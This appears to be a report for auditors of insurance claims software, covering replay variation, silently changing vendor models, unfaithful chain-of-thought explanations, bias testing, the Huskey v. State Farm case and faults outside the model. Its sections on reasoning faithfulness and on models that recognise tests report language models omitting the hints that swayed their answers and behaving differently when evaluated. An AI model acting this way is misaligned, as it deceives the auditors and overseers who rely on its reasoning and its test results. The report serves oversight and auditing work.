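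Twelve of the 14 services changed their verdict on at least one request. Within the first day, individual services changed their verdicts on 0 to 18 of the 70 requests. The passages they cited as evidence changed more often than the verdicts. Through one route, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 requests and cited different passages on 23.

Ordinary sampling may explain much of this, since twelve services rejected or ignored the request for temperature 0. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature 0, still gave inconsistent verdicts on four requests through one of its two routes. Suzuki's company also built a system around an open model on hardware it controlled, and that system returned identical output all 700 times. This is a practical option for an insurer that needs exact replays, but the insurer must keep the model, hardware type and software settings fixed.

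Legal questions without a clear answer can produce even more variation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US appeals in which the judges had disagreed and asked three models who should win each one, 20 times per model. At temperature 0, the models gave both answers on 10.6, 43.0 and 50.4 percent of the questions. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But a legal expert who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in either; they only weighed the arguments differently. Ambiguous policy wording could cause similar variation.

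### Vendors change and retire models

A model's name may refer to different models over time. Vendors offer *aliases*, names that move to newer versions, and *pinned snapshots*, names meant to stay with one version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that the DeepSeek alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. They found that all nine vendors they studied offered versioned names, but none let outsiders verify that the model answering a request was the one in the vendor's published safety tests.

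In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes in 189 hosted models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the single letter "x" and tracked the probabilities of the first token in its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 models. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and no vendor confirmed a change. An insurer could still use it to flag possible changes, for about 14 cents per model a year. Many services don't return probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text.

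A model can change or become unavailable within a year. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four models decide in September 2025 how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, vendors had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four-fifths as large. Vendors promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Under retention rules like California's, a claim file may therefore outlast the model behind the decision by years.

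### What a matching replay proves

A matching replay proves that the stored inputs and software version can produce the recorded output, which is good evidence against some kinds of error or tampering. If the stored routing model gave the basement claim a score of 0.30 on replay instead of the logged 0.81, the auditor would know that the model, an input or the logged score was wrong.

Re-running the model on the recorded inputs doesn't prove that those inputs produced the original output. An employee could have denied a claim by hand and run the software afterwards to fill in the log. Different inputs can also lead to the same result. The basement claim would fail the 2021 coverage check whether the recorded cause was "backed-up drain" or "flood". Only records written at the time can establish what happened.

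A match also doesn't show that the output was right. The old coverage rules would deny the basement claim every time. A correct decision to pay can also come with a wrong amount. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of six language models on insurance claims, the models were right about whether to pay in 74 to 80 percent of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in only 48 to 73 percent.

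If re-running a vendor's language model gives a different answer, that proves little, because the model may have sampled differently. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety analysis tool that, for this reason, doesn't guarantee identical output. The tool logs a hash of every request and response to prove what passed between it and the model. An insurer should also keep their full text.

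### Twenty replays of one claim

Replaying a request many times shows how much the answer depends on chance. Suppose another customer sends the insurer an invoice that reads "water came up through floor drain during storm". The language model records the cause as "flood", and the insurer denies the claim. An auditor sends the stored request to the same model version 20 times and gets "backed-up drain" 14 times and "flood" 6 times.

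The estimated chance of "flood" is 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12 to 54 percent. The model can therefore easily give the recorded answer, but another customer with the same invoice would probably have received "backed-up drain". This inconsistency is a fault in the process even if the denial was correct. The 14 replays that answered "backed-up drain" don't settle the cause, which depends on the plumber's evidence and the policy's definition of a flood. If the insurer had never stored the original answer, the auditor couldn't recover it from the replays, because the model could plausibly have given either answer.

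A few matching replays are weak evidence of stability. If a model gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the chance that k replays all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

Khatchadourian uses this formula to show that three replays would all agree 73 percent of the time and eight would all agree 43 percent of the time. Even 20 replays would all agree 12 percent of the time. An auditor who compares two systems should therefore replay each one the same number of times.

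### Feature attributions

Different kinds of explanation describe different things about a software decision. A *feature attribution* divides a predictive model's score among its inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, measures how much the score changes when each input becomes known, and averages that change over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

Suppose the routing model's average score is 0.10. Knowing only the cause of the damage raises it to 0.40, knowing only the amount raises it to 0.20, and knowing both raises it to 0.81. The cause adds 0.30 if it comes first and 0.61 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.455. The amount adds 0.10 or 0.41, so its share is 0.255. The two shares add up to the full rise of 0.71, but 0.31 of that comes from the combination of cause and amount, and the method splits it equally between them. An auditor who saw only the shares wouldn't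 know that neither input alone would have taken the claim over the threshold.

Attributions can still expose a bad signal. Amer Kayani, who runs a company that detects motor insurance fraud, describes an example in Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Explainability Becomes Key for Insurance Claims*. A fraud model in a Middle Eastern country treated weekend accidents after midnight as suspicious because, in its North American and European training data, such accidents often involved alcohol. In that country, alcohol was illegal and families commonly stayed out late. An attribution listing the time of the accident could have helped a local claims manager find the problem. But Kayani warns that attribution tools only approximate a model's reasoning. For the basement claim, an attribution would explain only the routing score, not the denial.

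### Does a model's stated reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text *faithful* if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. To test this, they add a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study that put six kinds of hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't take detail as a sign that an explanation is honest.

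Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, for example, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. A language model acting as judge then decided whether the reasoning had acknowledged the hint:

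| Group | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| All cases | 69.7% |
| Least faithful model | 39.7% |
| Most faithful model | 89.9% |
| Hint: the model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| Hint: a professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| Hint: an answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

The rates depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same cases gave 82.6 percent overall. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 percent while Anthropic had found 39 percent, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

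The low figure for earlier answers is a particular concern for appeals. If an insurer gives a language model the original denial along with the appeal, the model may follow the denial without mentioning it. An auditor could check for this by running the request with and without the denial.

Insurers also need to know whether they are storing the model's reasoning or only its final answer, which may reveal less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5 percent of the time, but the final answer did so only 28.6 percent of the time.

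*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes these experiments, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that searching for particular words can make reasoning look more or less faithful than it is. The criticism is fair, since an incomplete account may be accurate in what it includes. Exam questions with planted hints also differ from claim files. But an auditor who wants to rule out an improper influence needs a complete account, and these experiments give good reason not to assume that the model's reasoning provides one.

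### Reasons written after the decision

An employee or a language model may also write the reason after the decision. That reason can be true, but it is written to defend that outcome, and there may also be good reasons for the opposite one.

For one of Suzuki's requests, the model gave reasons for opposite verdicts in two runs, and either answer would look well supported to someone who saw only that run. The requirement was that a study test at least two glucose meters, with ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, the model found the requirement satisfied and quoted a study of ten meters. In the other, it found the requirement not satisfied and quoted other studies from the same document, with five meters and two measurements each.

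In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough in Insurance*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, Prudential director Bhargavi Vepuri gives the example of software that reports it sent a claim for review because the customer's information didn't match the policy. From that explanation alone, an auditor can't tell which version of the policy the software used, whether the mismatch was only a matter of formatting, or whether a reviewer agreed.

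### Using an explanation as a lead

The strongest argument for explanations is that they contain statements an auditor can check. The letter about the flooded basement relied on three: a drain had backed up, the endorsement covered failed sump pumps, and it did not cover backed-up drains. Only the third was false, and checking it would lead the auditor directly to the outdated endorsement.

Khatchadourian suggests measuring what share of an output's checkable statements the stored evidence supports. This letter would score two out of three, but the one false statement decided the claim. An auditor should therefore give more weight to the statements that the outcome depends on.

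An explanation is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. If a model's reasoning mentions the customer's postal district, the auditor has a good reason to investigate, but the district may have influenced the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### The reason in the letter and the cause in the software

Under NAIC's template, a denial letter has to name the policy clause behind the denial. The cause of the software's output is a separate question, as these examples from the invented insurer show:

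| Reason in the letter | What happened in the software | Is the letter's reason valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The endorsement doesn't cover backed-up drains | The coverage rules used an outdated edition | No, although it accurately describes the failed check |
| The policy had lapsed before the loss | A high fraud score sent the claim to an investigator, who noticed the lapse | Yes, although the lapse didn't cause the referral |
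| The customer reported the loss too late | The model flagged the claim because of the customer's postal district, and a reviewer then found the delay | Perhaps, but the insurer may be checking some districts more strictly than others |

The customer needs the reason under the policy to dispute it. The auditor also needs the cause in the software, because the third letter could be correct in every case while the insurer overlooked equally late reports from other districts.

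An insurer can't satisfy its duties by repeating the software's result. McGuireWoods, a law firm writing for policyholders, notes that under the NAIC's model law, refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation is an unfair practice. The firm argues that if an insurer can't explain a denial because an opaque algorithm produced it, courts and regulators may doubt that the insurer investigated properly.

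### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

EU law can give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision itself. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what the answer must contain (summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

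The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

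The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), it applies to organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The case wasn't about insurance, but an EU insurer whose software denied a claim without human involvement would probably have to give the required explanation on request. The duty is less clear when an employee approves the software's recommendation. In the Austrian case, the company that produced the score had to explain it, even though another company refused the contract, so an employee's approval may not remove the insurer's duty.

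For the basement claim, an explanation of this kind might be that the insurer took the cause of damage from the invoice, compared it with the endorsement's list and would have paid for a failed sump pump. That would be true, but the customer wouldn't learn that the list was out of date unless the explanation named the edition. The words "actually applied" also make it risky for the insurer to answer with a rationale invented afterwards. If a vendor's language model made the decision, the insurer may not be able to say for certain how different data would have changed it, because the same data can produce different answers. The insurer also can't refuse to answer just because the vendor considers the model a trade secret.

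## What does testing the model show?

To test a model, an auditor gives it claims with known answers and counts its mistakes. The test can cover thousands of claims in an hour, and the auditor can run it before the software decides any real claims. The result can't be more accurate than the known answers, and it applies only to the model version and kind of claims tested.

### Finding a fault before it reaches a customer

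An acceptance sample of 109 files would miss the invented insurer's outdated endorsement 58 percent of the time, and could find it only after the insurer had denied valid claims. A tester could have found the problem on 1 July 2025, the day the insurer introduced the new edition, by entering a made-up claim for a backed-up drain under a policy with that edition. The coverage rules would have rejected the claim, and the tester would have seen from the new endorsement that the rejection was wrong.

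A tester can also try situations that a year's claims may not contain. If the rules deal with 20 causes of loss and 15 endorsement editions, 300 invented claims cover every combination. The tester can change one fact and keep everything else the same. This is impossible with closed files, because a claim with a different cause usually also has a different house, amount and reviewer.

But the tester has to test the faulty part of the software, here the coverage rules and not the routing model.

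### Accuracy on past claims

The usual test runs the model on held-out claims, which are past claims that the developers kept out of its training, and compares its outputs with the correct answers. *Sensitivity* is the share of uncovered claims that the routing model flags, and *specificity* is the share of covered claims that it doesn't flag. At the invented insurer, sensitivity is 90 percent and specificity is 95 percent.

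Overall accuracy is less useful. The routing model handles 47,375 of the year's 50,000 claims correctly, or 94.75 percent. A model that never flagged anything would pay every uncovered claim and still be right on 95 percent of claims.

Sensitivity is also harder to estimate precisely when uncovered claims are rare. A test on 10,000 past claims would include only about 500 uncovered ones, so the margin of error would be 2.6 percentage points for sensitivity, compared with 0.4 for specificity.

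Both rates depend on the threshold. In a *threshold sweep*, the tester calculates them at several thresholds from the same scores. For the invented insurer, a sweep might give these results:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Uncovered claims paid | Valid claims sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 96% | 88% | 100 | 5,700 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 95% | 250 | 2,375 |
| 0.70 | 75% | 98% | 625 | 950 |

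Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, tested a model that answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided". The last answer sends the case to a person or another check. The model was right on 82.6 percent of 44,597 held-out cases and did worst on those it should have deferred. Chandrasekaran, whose company developed the model, says each new field needs its own validation, so these figures don't predict how well it would handle claims. The model reads at most 128 tokens, about a paragraph of text, and many claim documents are longer.

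A test of claims software also needs to score the payout amount separately, because the language models in *InsClaimBench* sometimes correctly approved a claim but got the amount wrong.

### Can the auditor trust the model's probabilities?

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of the claims that a calibrated routing model gives a 0.80 probability of being uncovered, about 80 percent are uncovered.

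The invented insurer's model fails this test. It flags claims that score above 0.50, so more than half of the flagged claims should be uncovered, but only 48.6 percent are. Its average score over all claims is 0.10, twice the actual uncovered rate of 5 percent.

A common measure is the *expected calibration error*. The tester sorts the claims into groups by score, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share, and averages the gaps by group size:

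ECE = Σ (nᵦ / n) × |actual shareᵦ − average scoreᵦ|

Suppose the flagged claims have an average score of 0.70 and the others 0.039. The gap between the average score and the observed rate is then 21 points for the 4,625 flagged claims and about 3 points for the other 45,375. Averaged over all claims, this gives an expected calibration error of 0.05, which looks small because most claims are simple ones with low scores. An auditor should therefore also ask for the gap among the flagged claims.

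### Pairs that differ in one fact

The auditor tests whether an irrelevant fact affects the output by making two versions of a claim that differ only in that fact. Suppose the auditor copies 1,000 past claims and changes the customer's postal district from north to south in each copy. The model flags 80 claims in both versions, 30 only in the southern version and 10 only in the northern one.

The model's answer changes for 40 claims, or 4 percent. If the routing model always gives the same score for the same inputs, the district caused all 40 changes. With a language model, some of the changes could be due to chance, so the auditor should also send pairs of identical claims to measure how often their answers differ. If all 40 changes were due to chance, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time.

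The auditor has to decide which facts are irrelevant to a claim. The district a house is in may help establish whether a river flooded it, but it doesn't affect whether an endorsement covers a backed-up drain.

A model can also pass this test and still treat the two districts differently. For example, houses in the south may be older, and the model may be more likely to flag claims on older houses. The test would miss this because changing the district on a claim doesn't change the age of the house. To detect it, the auditor has to compare real claims from both districts.

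### Typing errors and extra questions

A perturbation test changes the form of an input but not its meaning. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) ran such tests on five open models that choose among fixed answers in a single calculation, without writing text. Companies use models of this kind for routing and policy checks.

Delaunay used 300 cases from each of three sets. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. HANS is a harder version in which the two sentences share many words even when one doesn't follow from the other. The third set contains invented emergency department notes, which the model sorts by urgency.

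The changes included misspelling a fifth of the main words, though never words such as "not", listing the possible answers in a different order, and asking two questions in one request. These are the shares of answers that changed for the four smaller models:

| Model | Parameters | Misspelled words (e-SNLI) | Answers listed in a different order | Yes-or-no question asked together with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
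| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 17% | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 5.0% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 8.3% | 0.0% | 9.2% |

Larger models were less affected by a new order of answers, but not always by an extra question. The largest, Clef-27B, changed 16.9 percent of its yes-or-no answers when it also received a multiple-choice question. The effect was mostly on whichever question came later in the request. In a run of 450 cases, Tev1-0.8B changed 22.4 percent of its answers to the yes-or-no question when that question came second and 0.9 percent when it came first. Adding an unrelated question, whether the text was in English, had much less effect.

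Claims software might send the model a single request for both the cause of loss and whether the policy covers it. An auditor who asked the two questions separately could get different answers from those customers received, so the test requests should use exactly the same format as the live ones.

Delaunay also found that the "confidence" these models return is not the chance of being right. In the four smaller models, it measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

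confidence = 1 − H(p) / ln K, where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here K is the number of possible answers and pₖ is the probability of answer k. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the confidence is only 0.632. An insurer that mistook this confidence for a probability when setting its threshold would send many more claims to reviewers than it intended.

The probabilities can also be wrong. On HANS, Tev1-0.8B gave its chosen answers an average probability of 88 percent but was right 66 percent of the time. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards reduced its expected calibration error from 0.213 to 0.042, so an insurer can often correct this fault without replacing the model.

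None of the cases came from insurance, and the urgency notes were too easy to show differences among the better models. Delaunay also tested Gemma4-8B, a conventional language model, in a mode that writes structured answers. It got all 150 urgency notes right but only 54 percent of 150 HANS cases, where guessing would get about half. So a model's perfect score on one set of cases is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

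### Watching for drift

Even if a model stays the same, it can become less accurate as the claims change. This is called *drift*. For example, repair prices may rise, a new type of pump may fail in a new way, or fraudsters may learn which claims the software pays automatically.

The auditor can't measure accuracy every week because someone first has to establish the correct answers, but the share of flagged claims is available immediately. The invented insurer closes about 960 claims a week and flags 9.25 percent of them, or about 89. With only chance variation, the number would fall between about 71 and 107 in 95 percent of weeks. If it rises to 130, something has probably changed, though it may only be that a storm brought in more uncovered flood claims. The auditor has to read some of the files to find out.

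The number of flagged claims can stay the same even if the model gets worse, for example if it flags 20 more valid claims and 20 fewer uncovered ones.

### Comparing groups of customers

A model with good overall figures may make far more mistakes for one group. Suppose the invented insurer's customers belong to two groups:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
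| Uncovered claims that the model flags | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 450 of 500 (90%) | 2,250 of 2,500 (90%) |
| Covered claims that the model flags | 1,520 of 38,000 (4%) | 855 of 9,500 (9%) | 2,375 of 47,500 (5%) |
| Share of flagged claims that are uncovered | 54% | 34% | 49% |

A customer in group B with a valid claim is more than twice as likely to face a review as one in group A. The model finds uncovered claims equally well in both groups, so comparing its sensitivity between them would not reveal this difference.

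To compare how the model treats different groups, the auditor needs to know each customer's group, the model's output and the correct answer for each claim. If the claim file doesn't record a trait such as race, the auditor may have to survey customers or estimate it from names and addresses. Estimates put some people in the wrong group, which usually makes a real difference between groups look smaller. The auditor also needs the type and size of each loss to compare similar claims. The file should include the dates of each step and any requests for documents, because the harm may be a delay rather than a denial.

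The smaller group must contain enough claims to measure the difference precisely. With 200 valid claims from each group, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 4.8 points, compared with 1.5 points for 2,000 from each.

Nearly a third of the health insurers that the NAIC surveyed did not regularly test their models for bias, according to Bailey in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias*.

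### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued State Farm Fire & Casualty in December 2022 over an alleged disparity of this kind. A second Black homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined the case in March 2023. They say the company has used software since at least 2018 to predict fraud and decide which claims need more scrutiny, and that it delays Black customers' claims more often. Their main statistical evidence is a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest, with these results in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023):

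| | White customers | Black customers | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Farm processed the claim within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| State Farm asked for more material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Customer had three or more contacts with employees | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The gap in requests for more material is the strongest evidence of unequal treatment. But the survey measured the whole process, including what employees did, so it can't show that software caused the gap. Differences in the type or size of the losses could also explain part of the gap.

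Wynn's claim resembles a paired test. The same storm damaged Wynn's roof and the roof of a white neighbour who also had a State Farm policy, and Wynn's claim allegedly took about three months longer. But Wynn can't hold everything else constant as a tester can, and one pair can't establish a pattern.

State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not specified which tools they meant. In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed some of the claims but let one Fair Housing Act claim continue. That claim alleges *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice harms one group more even if nobody intended it. Kendall found that the plaintiffs "plausibly allege a connection" between State Farm's policy and the disparities, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). At that stage, a court assumes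 the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the disparities exist.

In February 2024, a magistrate judge noted that the plaintiffs didn't know whether the alleged tools existed and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The judge told both sides to identify the tools first and left claims data for the whole group of customers to a later phase. An auditor would need that data to compare error rates.

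The parties were still exchanging evidence on 19 February 2026, and the court had not certified the case as a class action, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. The legal basis may also weaken. The US housing department has proposed removing liability for discriminatory effects from its regulations, and 24 state attorneys general oppose the proposal, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Coalition of Attorneys General Opposing Rollback* (2026). The proposal would change the regulations but not the Act.

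### When past decisions serve as the correct answers

Establishing the correct answer for thousands of claims is expensive, so testers may use the insurer's past decisions instead. The model is then scored as correct when it repeats the insurer's mistakes.

Take the earlier example in which the invented insurer's reviewers wrongly denied 1,900 of the 4,150 claims they denied. A tester who treats every denied claim as uncovered and every paid claim as covered gets these results:

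| Measure | Against the correct answers | Against past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% (2,250 of 2,500) | 100% (4,150 of 4,150) |
| Specificity | 95% (45,125 of 47,500) | 99% (45,375 of 45,850) |
| Share of flagged claims that are uncovered | 49% (2,250 of 4,625) | 90% (4,150 of 4,625) |

Sensitivity is perfect because reviewers can deny only the claims that the model sends them. The software pays the rest, and the tester counts those payments as correct.

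Fraud models have a similar problem, because insurers find fraud only where they look for it. Suppose each of two groups files 10,000 claims, including 200 fraudulent ones, and investigators check a random 10 percent of the first group's claims and a random 20 percent of the second's. They find about 20 frauds in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on those results would predict twice as much fraud in the second group, and a test against the same results would make that prediction look accurate. The plaintiffs in Huskey allege that closer scrutiny of Black customers finds more fraud, which leads to even closer scrutiny.

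The remedy is for experts to decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the original decision. The sample must include automatic payments, and sensitivity is hard to measure because so few of these are uncovered claims. If the experts read 1,000 automatic payments and find six uncovered claims, the true number among all 45,375 could be from about 100 to 590. The model's sensitivity could then be between 79 and 96 percent, even if the auditor knew exactly how many flagged claims were uncovered.

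### Test claims may be cleaner than live ones

Developers often leave claims with missing fields or unreadable photographs out of the test set because they are hard to score. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of clean claims and 80 percent of these messy ones. Its error rate is 5.75 percent on a test set where 5 percent of claims are messy, but 9.5 percent in use if 30 percent of live claims are messy.

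Closed files can also contain evidence that arrived after the decision. If the customer with the flooded basement sent a second plumber's report with her appeal, a test on the final file would give the model information that the software didn't have in March. The tester should use only what the insurer had received when the software ran, and draw the test claims from a later period than the training claims.

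### Is the tested version the one in use?

A test result applies to a particular model with particular instructions, thresholds and retrieved documents. If the insurer changes the instructions after the test, the result may no longer hold, even if the model's name stays the same.

When the insurer holds the model file, the auditor can compare hashes to check whether it is the file that was tested. Delaunay stored every response under a hash of the model and the request, so anyone can check which model produced it. Chandrasekaran recommends recording the test data, thresholds and commands as well, so that someone else can repeat the evaluation.

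An outside auditor can't hash a model on a vendor's computers, but can send the same few hundred test claims to the live service at regular intervals. If many more answers change between these rounds than between repeated runs on the same day, the earlier test result may no longer apply.

### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that advanced language models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that they get better at spotting artificial details as they become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

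A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than in normal use. OpenAI describes a study in which six models respected warnings less often in a test than in comparable real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). When the model correctly guessed the test's purpose, it respected the warning in 61 percent of attempts, compared with 23 percent when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real work, so the test remained useful for comparing them.

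None of this evidence comes from claims software, and a routing model that calculates a score from a few fields cannot reason about whether it is being tested. The risk is greater for language models and agents. An auditor can reduce it by sending stored live requests in their original form, without labels such as "test claim". But Infobae reports that even a simulation based on real conversations can look artificial to a model if the simulated replies from other programs are inconsistent. When testing a claims agent, the auditor should therefore use the stored replies from the original claim wherever possible.

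## What goes wrong outside the model, and how is the whole system audited?

An insurer can deny a valid claim even if every model it uses is accurate. The cause may be old policy data, a wrong threshold, a missing document or an error in the code that calculates payments. To find such faults, auditors follow claims through the whole system, from the notice of loss to the payment, denial or appeal. This takes longer than testing a model and requires access to more records, some of which belong to vendors.

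According to NAIC's August 2026 minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best told state regulators that an insurer has to control the model and the other parts of the system, including its instructions, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute, models did 59 percent better at multistep cyberattacks when they could use ten times as much computation, without any retraining. An insurer's approval of a model therefore may not cover what the model can do after employees give it more tools or wider permissions.

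### Faults that a model test misses

Each of these faults at the invented insurer would leave the routing model's test results unchanged:

| Part of the system | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy data | The coverage rules use an outdated endorsement | The insurer denies valid claims |
| Threshold | An employee enters 0.30 instead of 0.50 | Many more valid claims go to reviewers |
| Default value | The software records a missing invoice as a repair cost of $0 | The insurer closes the claim without payment |
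| Vendor setting | The document reader stops after ten pages | Evidence on page 12 has no effect |
| Letter template | The letter gives customers 30 days to appeal instead of 60 | Some customers give up valid appeals |
| Payment code | The program applies the limit and the deductible in the wrong order | Some customers receive too little |
| Appeals | The software repeats the same faulty coverage check | The insurer upholds wrong denials |

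With the same model scores, the wrong threshold would send 5,700 valid claims a year to reviewers instead of 2,375. If the reviewers still corrected one in five of these flags, they would wrongly deny 4,560 customers instead of 1,900.

When a claim has no invoice yet, the software uses a default repair cost of $0 and can't distinguish the missing invoice from a repair that cost nothing. Because $0 is below any deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays), the software closes the claim. Test claims usually have complete documents, so the fault doesn't appear in testing.

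Payment code can turn a correct decision into a wrong amount. Suppose the insurer reverses its denial of the basement claim for $8,400, and the endorsement has a $1,000 deductible and a $5,000 limit. If the policy subtracts the deductible from the loss before applying the limit, the remaining $7,400 exceeds the limit, so the customer should receive $5,000. A program that applies the limit first and then subtracts the deductible would pay $4,000. Both methods give the same result for losses up to $5,000, so an auditor who checked only small claims would miss the error.

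A fault in the appeals process can hide the original error. Suppose 25 of the 250 customers affected by the endorsement fault file appeals, and the software checks their claims against the same outdated list. All 25 appeals fail, and a manager may take this as a sign that the denials were right.

### When the policy changes during a claim

Policy data can also go out of date while an agent is working on a claim. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace. An agent opened a policy page that showed the reimbursement limit. When the agent moved to the approval form, the test program changed the limit in the database without announcing it. The agent had 40 actions to finish the claim and could return to the policy page at any time.

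The correct amount was

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

For example, if a claim is $3,000, the deductible is $200 and the limit has fallen from $2,500 to $2,000, the agent should approve $2,000. An agent that used the old limit would approve $2,500.

Each model handled the same ten claims under two conditions. In one, the agent received no further information before approving the claim. In the other, it received the current policy record again, including the new limit but not the amount to approve.

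| Model | Correct without the policy shown again | Correct with the policy shown again | Probability of such an uneven result by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | No difference |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6.3% |

Without the extra display, Opus 5 looked up the policy again after the change in all ten runs. Sonnet 5 did so in one run and used the old limit in the other nine.

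The probabilities come from the claims on which the two conditions gave different results. Sonnet 5 got eight claims right only when the policy was shown again, and none right only when it wasn't. If the display made no difference, the chance that all eight would favour the same condition is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8 percent. For Gemini, all five differences favoured the display, but the figure is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.3 percent, which would have missed the usual 5 percent cut-off. Sonnet 5's result passed the test the researchers had chosen in advance, but a stricter correction for all twelve tests in the study raised its figure to 7.8 percent, above the cut-off.

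The study used ten claims and one run per condition, so it can't give reliable error rates or rank the models. Gemini also received its screen images differently from the Claude models. But the results show that an agent can calculate correctly from the wrong limit, and that a change to the screen may prevent this.

A model that checks again in one task may not do so in another. In a clinic booking task, an appointment's location changed after Opus 5 had seen it. The model completed 0 of 16 bookings correctly without extra information, 2 of 16 with a reminder and a link to the record, and 15 of 16 when the screen displayed the new location. It followed the link only once. One possible reason for the difference between the tasks is that the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar wording.

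An auditor must first establish which date's policy limit applies to a claim. In home insurance, the terms in force on the date of loss normally decide the claim, so an agent that applied a later limit would be wrong. The insurer could then display the applicable limit on the approval screen, which seems safer than adding a reminder to check it. The payment software could also recalculate the amount from the policy record.

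### Colossus and the choice of past settlements

The values an insurer enters into its software can affect payments as much as the calculation does. Colossus is a program that suggests settlement ranges for injury claims, mostly after car accidents. An adjuster enters the injuries and treatment, and the program converts them into severity points. The insurer sets how much money the points are worth, a step called *tuning*, using its past settlements as a guide.

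Suppose an insurer has ten past settlements for injuries of the same severity, nine for $9,000 and one for $29,000. The average is $11,000. If the insurer leaves out the $29,000 settlement, the average falls to $9,000, and the program's suggested payments for similar injuries fall by 18 percent. There may be a good reason to exclude an unusual case, but if the insurer excludes only high settlements, it will underpay many people. A test of whether the program gives worse injuries more points would not detect this.

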